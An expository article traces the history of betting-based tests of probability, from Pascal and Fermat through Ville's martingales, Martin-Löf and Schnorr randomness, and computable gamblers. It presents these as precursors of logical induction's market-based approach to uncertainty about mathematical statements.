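# Game-theoretic probability, Ville's martingales and defensive forecasting as precursors of logical induction

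## Probabilities as prices and the gambler who tests them

Logical induction is a method for assigning probabilities to mathematical statements that nobody has yet proved or refuted, and for improving those probabilities as more computing time becomes available. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) treats a reasoner's probabilities as market prices. Its one requirement is that no efficient computer program should be able to make unlimited profits by trading at those prices while its possible losses stay bounded.

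The test has precursors going back to the 1930s, when the French mathematician Jean Ville used gamblers to judge whether a run of outcomes fits a stated probability. Around 1970 other mathematicians restricted the gamblers to strategies a computer could carry out. In the 2000s Vladimir Vovk, Akimichi Takemura and Glenn Shafer showed how a forecaster who knows a gambler's strategy in advance can, under a mild condition, choose probabilities that keep the strategy from winning. They called this technique defensive forecasting. By then Shafer and Vovk had rebuilt much of probability theory on betting games, under the name game-theoretic probability. These works share a few ideas, most of which need only arithmetic.

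### A probability as a price

In *How to base probability theory on perfect-information games*, Shafer, Vovk and Chychyla (2009) trace the idea that a probability is a price to letters that Blaise Pascal and Pierre Fermat exchanged in 1654. Peter and Paul are playing for 64 pistoles (gold coins), and each is equally likely to win any round. Peter needs one more win to take the prize and Paul needs two. If they stop now, how much should Paul get?

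Fermat counted cases, supposing that Peter and Paul always play two more rounds. Paul takes the prize in one of the four equally likely results, so he should get a quarter of it, 16 pistoles. Pascal agreed with the number but disliked the reasoning, since a win for Peter in the next round would end the game and there would be no second round. Pascal worked backwards instead. If Paul wins the next round, the two are level and his position is worth half the prize, 32. Before that round he has an even chance of holding 32 or nothing, which is worth 16.

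Pascal's 16 is literally a price. Paul can stake 16 pistoles on the next round and, if he wins, stake the resulting 32 on the round after it. He ends with 64 if he wins both rounds and with nothing otherwise. If the prize is 1 instead of 64, the price is 1/4. On this view, the probability of an event is the price of a payoff that is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not.

A *share* in an event is a ticket with that payoff. A *forecast* is a number p between 0 and 1 that someone announces for the event, and it is also the price at which anyone may buy or sell shares. Selling a share means receiving p now and owing 1 if the event happens. If the forecast for rain tomorrow is 0.80, someone who believes that is too high sells shares, and someone who believes it is too low buys them.

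Shafer and colleagues turn this into a game with three players. In every round Forecaster announces a price, Skeptic decides how many shares to trade at that price, and then Reality decides the outcome. All three see every move. Skeptic may trade fractions of a share, and a negative number of shares means a sale. Write p(n) for the price in round n, S(n) for the number of shares, and y(n) for the outcome, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if not. Skeptic's running wealth, the *capital* K, then follows one rule:

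K(n) = K(n−1) + S(n)(y(n) − p(n)).

Each share costs p and pays y, so the gain is the number of shares times (y − p). Suppose Skeptic starts with 1 dollar and plays three rounds.

| Round | Price p | Shares S | Outcome y | Gain S(y − p) | Capital K |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 1 | 1 | +0.50 | 1.50 |
| 2 | 0.80 | −2 | 0 | +1.60 | 3.10 |
| 3 | 0.30 | 4 | 0 | −1.20 | 1.90 |

In the second round, Skeptic sells two shares for a total of 1.60 and owes nothing because the event doesn't happen. In the third, Skeptic pays 1.20 for four shares that turn out worthless.

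If the event in some round has chance p, Skeptic's average gain is zero whatever the stake S, because the gain is S(1 − p) with chance p and −Sp with chance 1 − p. Mathematicians call capital that arises from such fair bets, as a function of the outcomes so far, a martingale. Ville made martingales the centre of his theory. Since Skeptic has no advantage on average against correct prices, a Skeptic who keeps winning is a sign that the prices are wrong.

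### Dutch books

A gambler can show that some prices are bad before the outcome is known. Suppose Forecaster prices a share that pays 1 if it rains tomorrow at 0.60, and a share that pays 1 if it doesn't at 0.55. Skeptic sells one of each for 1.15, owes 1 whatever the weather, and keeps 0.15. Had the prices been 0.40 and 0.45, Skeptic would have bought both shares for 0.85 and collected 1. To rule out such guaranteed profits, the prices of an event and its negation must sum to 1.

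A set of bets that guarantees a loss to one side is a *Dutch book*. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments* explains that such a set exists whenever prices break the axioms of probability, which require every price to lie between 0 and 1, a tautology to cost 1, and the price of "A or B" to equal the sum of the prices of A and B when they cannot both happen. John Kemeny and R. Sherman Lehman independently proved the converse in 1955, that no finite set of bets guarantees a loss to someone whose prices obey the axioms. The Italian mathematician Bruno de Finetti called such prices *coherent*.

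Philosophers have long argued over how much this proves about rational belief. A person with incoherent prices can refuse to bet, or might meet a bookmaker who takes the wrong side and so guarantees the person a gain. Neither objection applies to the game above, because Forecaster must trade at the announced price and Skeptic chooses both the side and the size of the bet.

The more serious limitation for judging forecasts is that coherence has little to do with accuracy. Suppose a coin lands heads about half the time, and a Forecaster prices heads at 0.90 and tails at 0.10 before every toss. The two prices sum to 1, so nobody can make a Dutch book against them, but they are very inaccurate.

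### Growing rich without unlimited debt

A gambler can expose bad prices by betting against them repeatedly. Suppose a share that pays 1 dollar if a coin lands heads always sells for 0.90 dollars. Skeptic starts with 1 dollar and, before each toss, sells as many shares as there are dollars in hand. With capital K, Skeptic loses 0.10 on each of K shares if the coin lands heads, leaving 0.9K, and gains 0.90 on each if it lands tails, leaving 1.9K. One head and one tail together multiply the capital by 0.9 × 1.9 = 1.71. After twenty tosses, ten of them tails, Skeptic has about 214 dollars and could never have lost more than the initial dollar.

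The test must limit the gambler's borrowing, because a gambler with unlimited credit can make money even when the prices are right. For example, a gambler can bet one dollar on heads at 0.50 for a fair coin and double the stake after each loss until heads comes up. The first win recovers all the losses plus one dollar. After ten straight losses, though, the gambler is down 1,023 dollars and must risk another 1,024 to finish one dollar ahead. Heads will almost surely come up eventually, so a gambler who can keep borrowing will almost surely profit, and that profit is no evidence against the forecasts.

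Shafer (2023), in *Improving Data Analysis by Testing by Betting*, states the proper rule as a principle of statistics: if a gambler starts with one unit of capital and never risks more than that, the bets discredit the forecaster to the extent that the final capital is large. The score is the ratio of final to initial capital. Skeptic's score in the three-round example is 1.90, and the 3.10 held after round two does not count because Skeptic kept betting and lost some of it. Shafer also requires anyone who makes several attempts to add them up. If ten gamblers start with a dollar each, nine go broke and one finishes with 8 dollars, the score is 8/10, and the forecaster has passed. A dollar spent on a single event priced at 0.05 buys twenty shares, so a score of 20 is as surprising as seeing one event of probability 1/20, named beforehand, come true.

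The same rule defines success over infinitely many rounds. A gambler *beats* a forecaster if the gambler's capital grows without bound and never falls below some fixed floor. The level of the floor doesn't matter, because a 50-dollar credit line is equivalent to starting with 50 dollars more.

This standard is stricter than the Dutch book, since the prices of 0.90 and 0.10 pass the older test but fail this one. It is also more lenient, because a forecaster who announces nonsense for a hundred rounds and sensible prices ever after loses only a finite sum to each gambler, so no gambler beats them. A forecaster fails only by making mistakes that some gambler can keep exploiting for ever. This is a sensible standard for a reasoner who is expected to learn, although a finite sum can be very large and the definition puts no limit on how long the learning takes.

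### Being unsure of a digit of pi

Settling uncertainty about a coin toss requires looking at the coin, but a mathematical question can be settled by thought alone. According to Guinness World Records' *Pi-high computing achievement* (2026), the longest calculation of pi reached 314 trillion digits, so nobody knows the digit in the quintillionth decimal place, though anyone with enough time could work it out from the definition of pi. Garrabrant and colleagues call this condition *logical uncertainty*. Most people would put the chance that the digit is a 7 at one in ten, which seems reasonable, but the ordinary theory of probability rules that answer out. By its laws, if A implies B, then B is at least as probable as A. If the digit is a 7, that fact follows from the rules of arithmetic alone, so "1 + 1 = 2" implies it, and its probability must be 1, the same as that of "1 + 1 = 2". If the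 digit is not a 7, the same reasoning applied to the negation gives probability 0. One in ten is therefore wrong in either case, and only someone who already knows every consequence of the axioms can satisfy the theory.

The same difficulty arises with bets. Anyone who prices a logical truth below 1 is open to a sure loss. If the digit is a 7, a bookmaker who buys a share at 0.10 is certain to make 0.90. But this bookmaker must know the digit, or at least enough to choose the right side. Garrabrant and colleagues credit the philosopher Ellery Eells with observing in 1990 that de Finetti's kind of Dutch book requires only a bookmaker who knows a logical fact that the other party does not. The sure loss then reveals a difference in knowledge, and it is hard to see why it should count as evidence of bad reasoning. Eells, and Ian Hacking before him in 1967, called for a weaker standard. One way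 to weaken it is to disregard bookmakers who would have to compute too much.

### Which gamblers count

Even for coin tosses, the gamblers must be restricted in some way. Suppose Forecaster prices heads at 0.50 for twenty tosses. There are 2^20, or 1,048,576, possible lists of twenty guesses, and for each list there is a gambler who stakes everything on its guesses in turn. Whatever Reality does, one of these gamblers is right every time and turns 1 dollar into 1,048,576, while all the others go broke. Shafer's rule of adding up the attempts gives a score of exactly 1, as it should for fair prices. Over endless rounds, some gambler's list matches every future outcome, and Forecaster cannot be expected to withstand that gambler. A useful requirement is therefore that no gambler of some definite kind should win, rather than no gambler whatever. Four notions from mathematics and computer science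 recur in attempts to define that kind and to show that Forecaster can hold out against it.

A function is *computable* if some computer program produces its value for every input after finitely many steps, however many that may be. Some functions are not computable, such as the one that takes any program and returns whether it will ever stop running. A gambler is computable if a computable function determines its stakes.

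A program runs in *polynomial time* if its number of steps is at most a constant multiple of some fixed power of the input's size. Theorists usually use this as a stand-in for "fast enough to be practical". At size 50, a program that takes n³ steps needs 125,000, while one that takes 2ⁿ needs more than a quadrillion. In logical induction the size is the number of the day, so a trader can run for longer each day, within a polynomial limit.

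A function is *continuous* if small changes in its input make only small changes in its output. The rule "buy one share below 0.50, sell one share otherwise" is not continuous, because the stake jumps from +1 to −1 at a single price. A continuous version would buy less as the price rises toward 0.50, make no trade at 0.50, and sell gradually more above it. Garrabrant and colleagues point out that a trader with a continuous strategy who buys at one price and sells at another must do neither at some price in between, whereas the rule that jumps trades at every price.

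A *fixed point* of a function is a value that the function maps to itself. For example, f(x) = 1 − x/2 has the fixed point 2/3, since 1 − 1/3 = 2/3. Every continuous function that takes numbers between 0 and 1 to numbers between 0 and 1 has at least one fixed point. Its graph starts on or above the line y = x, ends on or below it, and has no jumps, so it must meet the line somewhere. A discontinuous function may have no fixed point, as with the function that equals 1 below 1/2 and 0 from 1/2 upwards. Fixed points matter here because a gambler's stake may depend on the price that Forecaster is about to announce, so Forecaster needs a price that remains acceptable once the gambler has reacted to it.

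One question connects Ville's gamblers to the traders in "Logical Induction" (2016): when can someone who knows nothing about the future set prices that no gambler of a given kind can beat?

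## 1919 to 1939: from von Mises's selection rules to Ville's martingales

In 1919 the applied mathematician Richard von Mises proposed that probability theory should study random sequences, which he called *collectives*, much as geometry studies lines and planes. His theory of what probability is included the first mathematical definition based on the idea that certain betting systems ought to fail. Ville invented his martingales to repair a weakness in that definition.

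Von Mises called a sequence of ones (heads) and zeros (tails) a *collective* if the frequency of ones among the first n outcomes approached some limit p as n grew, and no *selection rule* could change this limit. A selection rule decides from the outcomes so far whether to include the next outcome in a subsequence. It may select the tosses whose numbers are prime, or every toss that comes right after a head. It may not select the tosses that are heads, because that would mean looking at the outcome first. The sequence 101010... has a limiting frequency of 1/2, but it is not a collective, since the rule "select every odd-numbered toss" selects only ones.

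Selection is a kind of betting. Suppose a share in heads pays 1 if heads comes up and always costs p, and a gambler buys one share in every selected round. If s of the N selected rounds come up heads, the gambler has gained s − pN, or s/N − p per purchase. Von Mises's second requirement therefore means that the average gain per bet tends to zero for every selection rule. He pointed to the many people whose systems for beating the casino had failed in the long run. Bienvenu and Shen (2009), in *Algorithmic information theory and martingales*, call this game rather unnatural. The gambler always bets the same amount, may run up any debt, and wins only if the average gain per bet does not tend to zero.

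### Countably many rules

If every rule counts, there are no collectives except trivial ones with limit 0 or 1. Suppose the ones in a sequence fall in rounds 2, 3, 7 and so on. The rule that selects exactly those rounds is legitimate because it doesn't depend on the current outcome, and it selects only ones. Every nontrivial sequence has such a rule.

Several writers tried to save the definition by admitting very few rules. Arthur Copeland, Hans Reichenbach and Karl Popper in effect allowed only rules that select the tosses that come right after some fixed pattern, such as 101. According to *On the history of martingales in the study of randomness* (Bienvenu, Shafer and Shen, 2009), von Mises was not satisfied, because a simple algorithm can generate sequences that pass all these rules, and he did not think a predictable sequence could be random.

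Abraham Wald found a better restriction in 1935, after hearing Popper speak at a mathematical seminar in Vienna. Wald allowed any countable set of rules, meaning rules that one can number 1, 2, 3 and so on. This is enough in practice, because a logical system has at most countably many symbols and so can express only countably many rules. Collectives then exist for every p between 0 and 1. If a coin has chance p of heads, the tosses that a rule selects are also tosses of that coin, so the frequency of heads among them tends to p with probability one. Each rule therefore excludes a set of sequences that has probability zero, and countably many such sets together still have probability zero.

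In 1940 the logician Alonzo Church proposed a specific countable set, the computable selection rules, in *On the Concept of a Random Sequence*. Collectives exist for this set too, but no program can generate one. If a program could, a computable rule could run it one toss ahead and select only the tosses that come up one.

### Ville's counterexample

Ville attended the same seminar and asked whether collectives have all the properties that classical probability theory gives to random sequences with probability one. In 1939 he proved that they need not. For any countable set of selection rules, there is a sequence of zeros and ones in which every infinite subsequence the rules select has limiting frequency 1/2, yet no initial segment contains more zeros than ones.

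The construction is easy for a finite set of rules. The outcomes before each round determine which rules will select it, and these rules form the round's group. Outcomes in rounds with the same group alternate between 1 and 0, starting with 1. Here are the first eight rounds when rule A selects every round that follows a 1 and rule B selects the even-numbered rounds.

| Round | Group | Outcome | Ones minus zeros |
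|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | neither | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | A and B | 1 | 2 |
| 3 | A | 1 | 3 |
| 4 | A and B | 0 | 2 |
| 5 | neither | 0 | 1 |
| 6 | B | 1 | 2 |
| 7 | A | 0 | 1 |
| 8 | B | 0 | 0 |

After round 8 the pattern 11100100 repeats forever. Rule A selects 1, 1, 0, 0 in each cycle and rule B selects 1, 0, 1, 0, so ones have frequency 1/2 in both selections. With n rules, ones are still either level with zeros or one ahead within each group, so they are never behind in the whole sequence. There are at most 2ⁿ groups, so the lead never exceeds 2ⁿ and the frequency of ones tends to 1/2. It also tends to 1/2 in the rounds that any one rule selects, because these rounds consist of whole groups.

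With infinitely many rules, simply adding them to the list one at a time can fail, as Lieb, Osherson and Weinstein explain in *Elementary Proof of a Theorem of Jean Ville*. After each addition, rule 2 might select only one round, which the newest rule also selects. Every group containing rule 2 would then be new, so rule 2 would select only ones. To prevent this, they hold back the later rules. In each round, only the rules numbered up to some limit i count towards the group, and the limit goes past i only if each of these rules that selects the round has already counted more than 3ⁱ times under limit i. The i rules form at most 2ⁱ groups, each with at most one surplus 1. Among the rounds a rule selects, ones therefore lead zeros by at most a few times 2ⁱ in at least 3ⁱ rounds, a share that tends to zero as i grows.

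In Ville's sequence, the number of heads in the first n tosses never swings to one side of n/2. With a fair coin, the law of the iterated logarithm implies that, with probability one, the number of heads keeps swinging to both sides, and the swings come as close as one likes, infinitely often, to the size √(½ n ln ln n). At a million tosses, that is about 1,146 heads too many or too few.

The *Summary of the scientific work of Mr. Jean Ville* (2009), which Ville wrote in 1955, describes how he found the proof. He was looking for sequences whose frequency converges too fast, and the one-sidedness followed as a simple consequence. In the original argument, which Shafer translated as *A Counterexample to Richard von Mises's Theory of Collectives* (2005), the one-sidedness appears as a closing remark. Wald had already built a one-sided sequence with the alternating construction above, which is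 his proof that collectives exist. As Bienvenu and colleagues point out, that sequence never has fewer ones than zeros at any point.

### How a gambler can profit from the lead

In the eight-round example, the next outcome is a 1 whenever ones and zeros are level, so a gambler can stake everything on it. Ten such bets, the last in round 73, turn 1 dollar into 1,024. But this gambler is only using a selection rule that was missing from the list. Suppose the list contains, for every pair of numbers L and T, the rule "after round T, select whenever the lead is L", as Church's list does. If a one-sided sequence kept returning to its lowest lead, the next outcome would be a 1 each time, and one of these rules would select only ones. In a one-sided sequence that passes them all, the lead must therefore grow beyond every bound, though more slowly than the number of rounds.

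Suppose a gambler with 1 dollar buys one share in heads at 0.50 in every round. Each 1 brings in 50 cents and each 0 costs 50 cents, so the capital is always 1 dollar plus half the lead. It never falls below 1 dollar, and it grows without limit. If the lead is roughly the fourth root of the number of rounds, the gambler has about 17 dollars after a million rounds. The average gain per bet is then less than two thousandths of a cent and still shrinking, so by von Mises's standard the gambler has not found a winning system. Ville's standard is based on the gambler's capital instead of the average gain.

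Ville also let the gambler change the size of the bets, which matters when the gambler's information is vague. A gambler who always buys one share goes broke if the first few tosses are tails, even if 70% of the later ones are heads. Someone who suspects a bias but does not know its direction cannot choose a side in advance. Ville recalled being struck by Laplace's remark that a gambler who knows only that a coin is biased can gain an advantage on the first two flips by distributing the stakes well.

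He gave a strategy that works for any number of flips. After n tosses with r heads, put the fraction (r + 1)/(n + 2) of the current capital on heads and the rest on tails. If the price of heads is p, 1 dollar becomes

r!(n − r)!/(n + 1)! × 1/(pʳ(1 − p)ⁿ⁻ʳ).

At a price of 0.50, 70 heads in 100 tosses yield about 427 dollars, and so do 70 tails. An even split leaves 12 cents. With 600 heads in 1,000 tosses, the gambler has over 21 million dollars. To exploit a selection rule, the gambler uses this strategy only in the rounds the rule selects. The capital is then unbounded on every sequence where the rule changes the frequency of heads, so Ville's gamblers can detect every departure from randomness that selection rules can.

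### Martingales on binary strings

Let x be a finite string of outcomes, let x1 and x0 be the same string with a 1 or a 0 added, and let m(x) be the gambler's capital after x. At a price of 1/2, a gambler who holds S shares gains S/2 or loses S/2. Today's capital is therefore the average of tomorrow's two possible values:

m(x) = (m(x0) + m(x1))/2.

Ville called any function with this property a *martingale*. Gamblers had for centuries used the word for the strategy of doubling the stake after every loss. Ville first applied it to betting strategies in general and then to the capital they produce. The capital determines the strategy, since S = m(x1) − m(x0). At a price p the condition becomes m(x) = (1 − p)m(x0) + p·m(x1). A martingale is *nonnegative* if it never falls below zero, which means that the gambler never bets more than the money in hand, unlike a gambler who keeps doubling the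 stake on credit.

### Merging gamblers

Wald needed countably many selection rules, but Ville needed only one martingale, because one gambler can carry out countably many strategies at once. Number the strategies 1, 2, 3 and so on, each designed for a starting capital of 1 dollar. The merged gambler starts with 1 dollar, gives 50 cents to strategy 1, 25 cents to strategy 2, 12.5 cents to strategy 3, and so on, and makes all their bets on the corresponding scale. The total capital after x is

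M(x) = ½m₁(x) + ¼m₂(x) + ⅛m₃(x) + ...

The sum is finite because no strategy can more than double its money in a round, and M satisfies the averaging condition because each term does.

None of the strategies ever goes into debt, so the merged gambler always has at least as much money as any one strategy's share. If strategy 5 turns 1 dollar into 32 million, the merged gambler has at least 1 million. Whenever one strategy's capital grows without bound, so does M. If debts were allowed, this would fail because one strategy's losses could cancel another's gains. Garrabrant and colleagues use shrinking weights for the same purpose when they combine infinitely many traders.

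Bienvenu and Shen add that the merged gambler wins only if at least one member does, which is true of finitely many gamblers but not of infinitely many. Suppose gambler k stakes everything on heads for k tosses and then stops. Gambler k never has more than 2ᵏ dollars, but if every toss lands heads, the merged gambler has n + 1 dollars after n tosses.

A merged gambler can also beat every sequence in which ones never fall behind zeros. One of its strategies bets a fixed amount on one every round and stops if the money runs out. For each pair L and T, another strategy waits until after round T, then stakes everything on one whenever the lead of ones over zeros equals L. If the lead grows without bound, the first strategy gets rich. Otherwise there is a lowest lead L to which the sequence keeps returning, and after some round T the lead never drops below it. The strategy with that L and T then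 wins every bet and gets rich. The merged gambler gets rich in both cases because it divides its starting money among all these strategies.

### Ville's inequality

If the prices are right, large winnings are rare. By *Ville's inequality*, a nonnegative martingale that starts at 1 has probability at most 1/c of ever reaching c.

To prove the bound for a fair coin, suppose the gambler stops betting as soon as the capital reaches c. The capital is still a nonnegative martingale, so by repeated averaging its mean over all 2ⁿ strings of n tosses is 1. If the capital reaches c on a fraction q of the strings, those strings contribute at least qc to the mean and the others contribute at least zero, so qc ≤ 1 and q ≤ 1/c. The bound is the same for every n, so it also holds for an infinite game.

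For c = 20, the probability is at most 5%. Under any betting strategy, a gambler who starts with 1 dollar can reach 20 dollars at some point in at most 51 of the 1,024 possible strings of ten fair tosses. The bound can't be improved in general, because a gambler who stakes everything on heads each time reaches 32 dollars with probability exactly 1/32. *Prequential probability* (Vovk 2009) states the inequality for any forecaster whose prices depend on the earlier outcomes, provided those prices are the true probabilities. The proof is the same except that it uses a weighted average instead of a plain one.

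### Events of probability zero

If the capital of some nonnegative martingale grows without bound on every sequence in a set E, then by Ville's inequality E has probability at most 1/c for every c, and therefore probability zero. Ville also proved the converse, that for every event of probability zero, some nonnegative martingale tends to infinity on all of it.

In a finite game, the converse follows from arithmetic. Eleven of the 1,024 strings of ten tosses contain at least nine heads, so a share that pays 1 dollar in that event costs 11/1,024 of a dollar, and 1 dollar buys about 93 shares. The game only offers bets on the next toss, but the gambler can reproduce such a share by working backwards from the end, as Pascal did with the interrupted game. At each point, the share is worth the average of its two possible next values, which is the martingale condition.

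In an infinite game, E has probability zero if for each k there is a list of finite strings, with total probability at most 1/2ᵏ, such that every sequence in E begins with a string on the list. For each k, the gambler buys a share that pays 1 dollar if the sequence begins with a string on list k. All the shares together cost at most ½ + ¼ + ⅛ + ... = 1 dollar. If the sequence is in E, every share pays after finitely many tosses, so the gambler's capital passes every bound.

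For any event of probability zero, a gambler has a betting strategy that makes their capital grow without bound if the event happens. This includes the violation of any law that holds with probability one, such as the law of the iterated logarithm. The strategy depends on the event, though, and no sequence can withstand every martingale, for the same reason that no forecaster can withstand every list of guesses. Ville therefore considered only the martingales that can be stated in a given language, of which there are countably many. Around 1970, Claus-Peter Schnorr considered the computable martingales instead.

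### Reception

Few of Ville's contemporaries saw the point of his new definition. He announced his results in a short note in 1936, which William Feller reviewed in two sentences, unable to see why Ville would want to change the definition. Maurice Fréchet, Ville's thesis supervisor, presented the ideas at a conference in Geneva in 1937 as part of a general attack on collectives. Bienvenu and colleagues collect the reactions. Von Mises accepted the counterexample but saw no reason to change his theory because of it, and admitted that he did not understand the proposed replacement. De Finetti's summary of the conference misstated Ville's definition. As late as 1964, Paul Lévy wrote to Fréchet that he had never quite understood Ville's definition, and that Michel Loève and Aleksandr Khinchin had told him they hadn't either.

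Wald's objection was more substantial. He protested that critics had first faulted collectives for excluding too many sequences and now faulted them for excluding too few, and he doubted that every law about infinite sequences matters as much as the convergence of frequencies. That is a fair reply if the purpose is to define probability as a frequency. It is a weaker defence of using that frequency as a betting price, because a forecaster who keeps offering 0.50 on Ville's sequence will lose unlimited sums to a gambler who risks one dollar.

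Under French practice, Ville could not publish his proofs until the university accepted his thesis, and Fréchet delayed that by asking for more analysis. Ville defended the thesis in March 1939, months before the war, and then spent a year at the front and another in a German prison camp. The heavy notation in the book version obscured a simple construction. When Crépel looked for Ville in the 1980s, people in Paris said he was dead, but Crépel found him in a village in central France (Crépel 2009, *Jean Ville's recollections, in 1984 and 1985, concerning his work on martingales*).

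The American mathematician Joseph Doob credited Ville with the concept of a martingale and, from 1940 onwards, made it a central tool of the probability theory based on Andrei Kolmogorov's axioms. That theory starts from probabilities and does not require deciding whether a particular sequence is random, so Ville's original use for martingales was neglected. Church's 1940 article, which many thought had settled the subject of collectives, does not mention Ville.

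## 1966 to 1976: computable gamblers, random sequences and Levin's neutral measure

By the 1960s mathematicians had a more precise way than Ville's to decide which gamblers to consider. They could ask whether a computer program can carry out a gambler's strategy, rather than whether someone can state it in a given language. But the standard definition of a random sequence, which the Swedish mathematician Per Martin-Löf published in 1966, is based on statistical hypothesis tests and does not mention gamblers.

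To test whether a coin is fair, a statistician can choose a pattern that a fair coin would rarely produce, such as one with probability one in a thousand, and reject the coin if the pattern appears. Martin-Löf used an infinite series of such patterns, each rarer than the last. A *Martin-Löf test* is a program that prints, for each number k, a possibly infinite list of finite strings. A sequence of fair tosses must have probability at most 1/2ᵏ of beginning with a string on list k. An infinite sequence fails the test if, for every k, it begins with some string on list k, and it is *Martin-Löf random* if it fails no test.

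Ville's sequence, in which ones never fall behind zeros, fails a simple test no matter which selection rules it withstands. List k contains every string of n tosses in which ones never fall behind, with n large enough that fair tosses produce a string on the list with probability at most 2^-k. That probability is about √(2/(πn)), so list 10 needs strings of about 670,000 tosses, and each further list needs strings four times as long.

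Ville had already used lists like these to prove that, for any event of probability zero, a gambler has a strategy that makes them rich if the event occurs. Martin-Löf added only the requirement that a program can print the lists. Each test excludes a set of sequences with probability zero, and there are only countably many tests because there are only countably many programs. A sequence of fair coin tosses is therefore Martin-Löf random with probability one.

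### Schnorr's translation into betting

In 1971 the German mathematician Claus-Peter Schnorr showed that Martin-Löf's definition of randomness can be stated in terms of gambling. A sequence is Martin-Löf random exactly when no nonnegative, lower semicomputable martingale grows without bound on it. A function is *lower semicomputable* if a program can print, for each input, a rising series of estimates that converges to the function's value. The program need not indicate how close each estimate is.

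One half of the proof turns a gambler into a test. Suppose the gambler starts with 1 dollar and has capital m(x) after the string x. Let list k contain every string x with m(x) greater than 2ᵏ. A program can print this list, because if m(x) exceeds 2ᵏ then eventually one of the estimates does too. By Ville's inequality, the probability that fair tosses begin with a string on list k is at most 1/2ᵏ, as the definition requires. If the gambler's capital is unbounded on some sequence, then for every k the sequence begins with a string on list k, so it fails the test.

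The other half uses Ville's method for events of probability zero to turn a test into a gambler. The gambler spends 1 dollar in total on shares, one for each list. If a sequence fails the test, all the shares pay and the gambler gets rich.

This gambler's capital is only lower semicomputable because a list may keep growing forever. Suppose list 3 contains only the string 0000 so far. The share is worth at least 1/16 of a dollar, but the program could print another string a year from now that doubles the share's value, and no program can tell in general whether more strings are coming.

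The gambler's stake in the next round is m(x1) − m(x0), the difference between two numbers whose estimates are both still rising. The estimate of the difference can therefore go up or down at any time, and the gambler may never find out how much to bet, or even on which side. According to *How far is Kolmogorov-Loveland randomness from Martin-Löf randomness?* (Petrović, 2026), Schnorr objected to his own characterization for this reason and proposed to admit only gamblers whose capital a program can compute to any precision. Sequences on which no such gambler's capital grows without bound are called *computably random*.

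### One gambler who is as good as all the others

The advantage of lower semicomputable gamblers is that one of them can do the work of all. Merging them takes a list of them, and no program can tell in general which other programs describe a gambler. The solution is to correct the programs instead of sorting them. Run every program, treat whatever it prints as estimates of a gambler's capital, and raise the accepted figures only as far as two rules allow. The capital at the start may not exceed 1 dollar, and at every string x

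m(x) ≥ (m(x0) + m(x1))/2.

The inequality replaces the equation for a martingale. It allows the gambler to throw money away as well as bet at fair prices, and mathematicians call a capital function that satisfies it a *supermartingale*. The corrected programs produce exactly the lower semicomputable supermartingales that start with at most 1 dollar. The rule cannot be an exact equation, because a program cannot enforce equality between figures that are still rising.

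Merging the corrected gamblers with shrinking weights, as with Ville's martingales, gives the *universal supermartingale*. For each other gambler, it always has at least a fixed share of that gambler's money. A sequence is therefore Martin-Löf random exactly when the universal supermartingale's capital stays bounded. The same is true of some gamblers who never throw money away. *Computable Countermarkets and the Limits of Universal Trading* (2026) builds one from a universal Martin-Löf test, a test that every non-random sequence fails.

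A strongest gambler cannot be computable. Suppose for simplicity that a computable gambler's capital is always a rational number. In each round, some outcome gives this gambler no gain, because the average gain is zero. Choosing such an outcome every time produces a computable sequence on which the gambler never has more than the initial dollar. A second computable gambler can work out every outcome of that sequence in advance and double the money in each round.

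### What weaker gamblers miss

For every computable sequence, there is a computable gambler that beats it, but some sequences that no computable gambler beats are nearly computable. A program can produce such a sequence with a few bits of help. If all programs are numbered, k bits are enough to specify which of the first k describe a gambler whose capital is always an exact fraction. The program merges those gamblers into one and keeps choosing outcomes on which the merged gambler does not gain. It chooses outcomes 1 to 4 with one bit of help, outcomes 5 to 8 with two bits, and so on. It gives each new gambler so little weight that the merged capital rises by at most 1/2ᵏ. The merged capital never exceeds 1 dollar, so no computable gambler gets rich on the sequence.

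Yet the sequence is far from Martin-Löf random. Ten bits of help allow only 1,024 messages, and so at most 1,024 candidates for the first 40 outcomes, out of more than a trillion strings of that length. A program that tries all the messages in parallel can print the candidates, and the probability that fair tosses begin with one of them is less than one in a billion. A lower semicomputable gambler can bet on the candidates as they are printed, but a computable gambler would have to know how many are still to come.

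Schnorr also considered gamblers who must compute their stakes in time polynomial in the number of outcomes so far. On some computable sequences, none of these gamblers can make unlimited gains. A program can construct such a sequence by listing all polynomial-time strategies, running each with a time limit, dropping any that breaks the rules of fair betting, and merging the rest into one gambler. It then chooses each outcome so that the merged gambler does not gain. The program needs more time than any one of the gamblers has, but the procedure is still computable. Logical induction similarly has traders who run in polynomial time and a slower program that sets the prices.

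Around 1990 the American computer scientist Jack Lutz used such gamblers to compare the sizes of classes of computational problems, in a theory he called resource-bounded measure. A problem with yes-or-no answers becomes a sequence of ones and zeros when the answers for all inputs are listed in order. An input of length n comes at roughly position 2ⁿ, so a gambler whose running time is polynomial in the position takes time 2ᶜⁿ, for some constant c. Lutz counted a class of problems as small if a single polynomial-time gambler gets rich on the answers to every problem in it. Any one problem that a program can solve in time 2ᶜⁿ forms a small class, because the gambler can solve it and bet accordingly. The class of all such problems is not small, because for every polynomial-time gambler, one of these problems has an answer sequence on which the gambler never gains. Ordinary probability assigns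 zero to every countable class, so it cannot make this distinction.

Even lower semicomputable gamblers cannot make unbounded gains on some precisely defined sequences. One example is the binary digits of the probability that a computer will eventually stop when its program consists of random bits. These digits are Martin-Löf random, although a program can approximate the probability from below.

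### Betting in any order

A computable gambler becomes stronger, while remaining computable, if it can choose the order in which it bets on the outcomes. Imagine the outcomes as an endless row of cards lying face down. The gambler may turn over any card, with or without a bet, and use what it shows to decide which card to bet on next. Sequences on which no computable gambler gets rich in this way are *Kolmogorov–Loveland random*, after Andrei Kolmogorov and Donald Loveland, who independently proposed selection rules that read the outcomes out of order. Every Martin-Löf random sequence has this property, because the first half of Schnorr's proof works whatever the order of the bets. For decades nobody knew whether the converse holds, and *Separations of non-monotonic randomness notions* (2009) called this one of the major open problems of the field.

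A positive answer would have met Schnorr's objection by characterizing Martin-Löf randomness through gamblers who can compute their bets. Several results suggested a positive answer. If a program splits a Kolmogorov–Loveland random sequence into two infinite parts, at least one of them is Martin-Löf random. Petrović came closer in October 2026, though he still described the question as open. He rearranged sequences by storing each outcome at a position that depends on all the outcomes before it. Two computable gamblers who bet out of order are then enough, because for every sequence that is not Martin-Löf random, at least one of them gets rich on the rearranged version. He also proved that no computable rearrangement achieves this for gamblers who must bet in order, even if a program may fail to produce some of their stakes.

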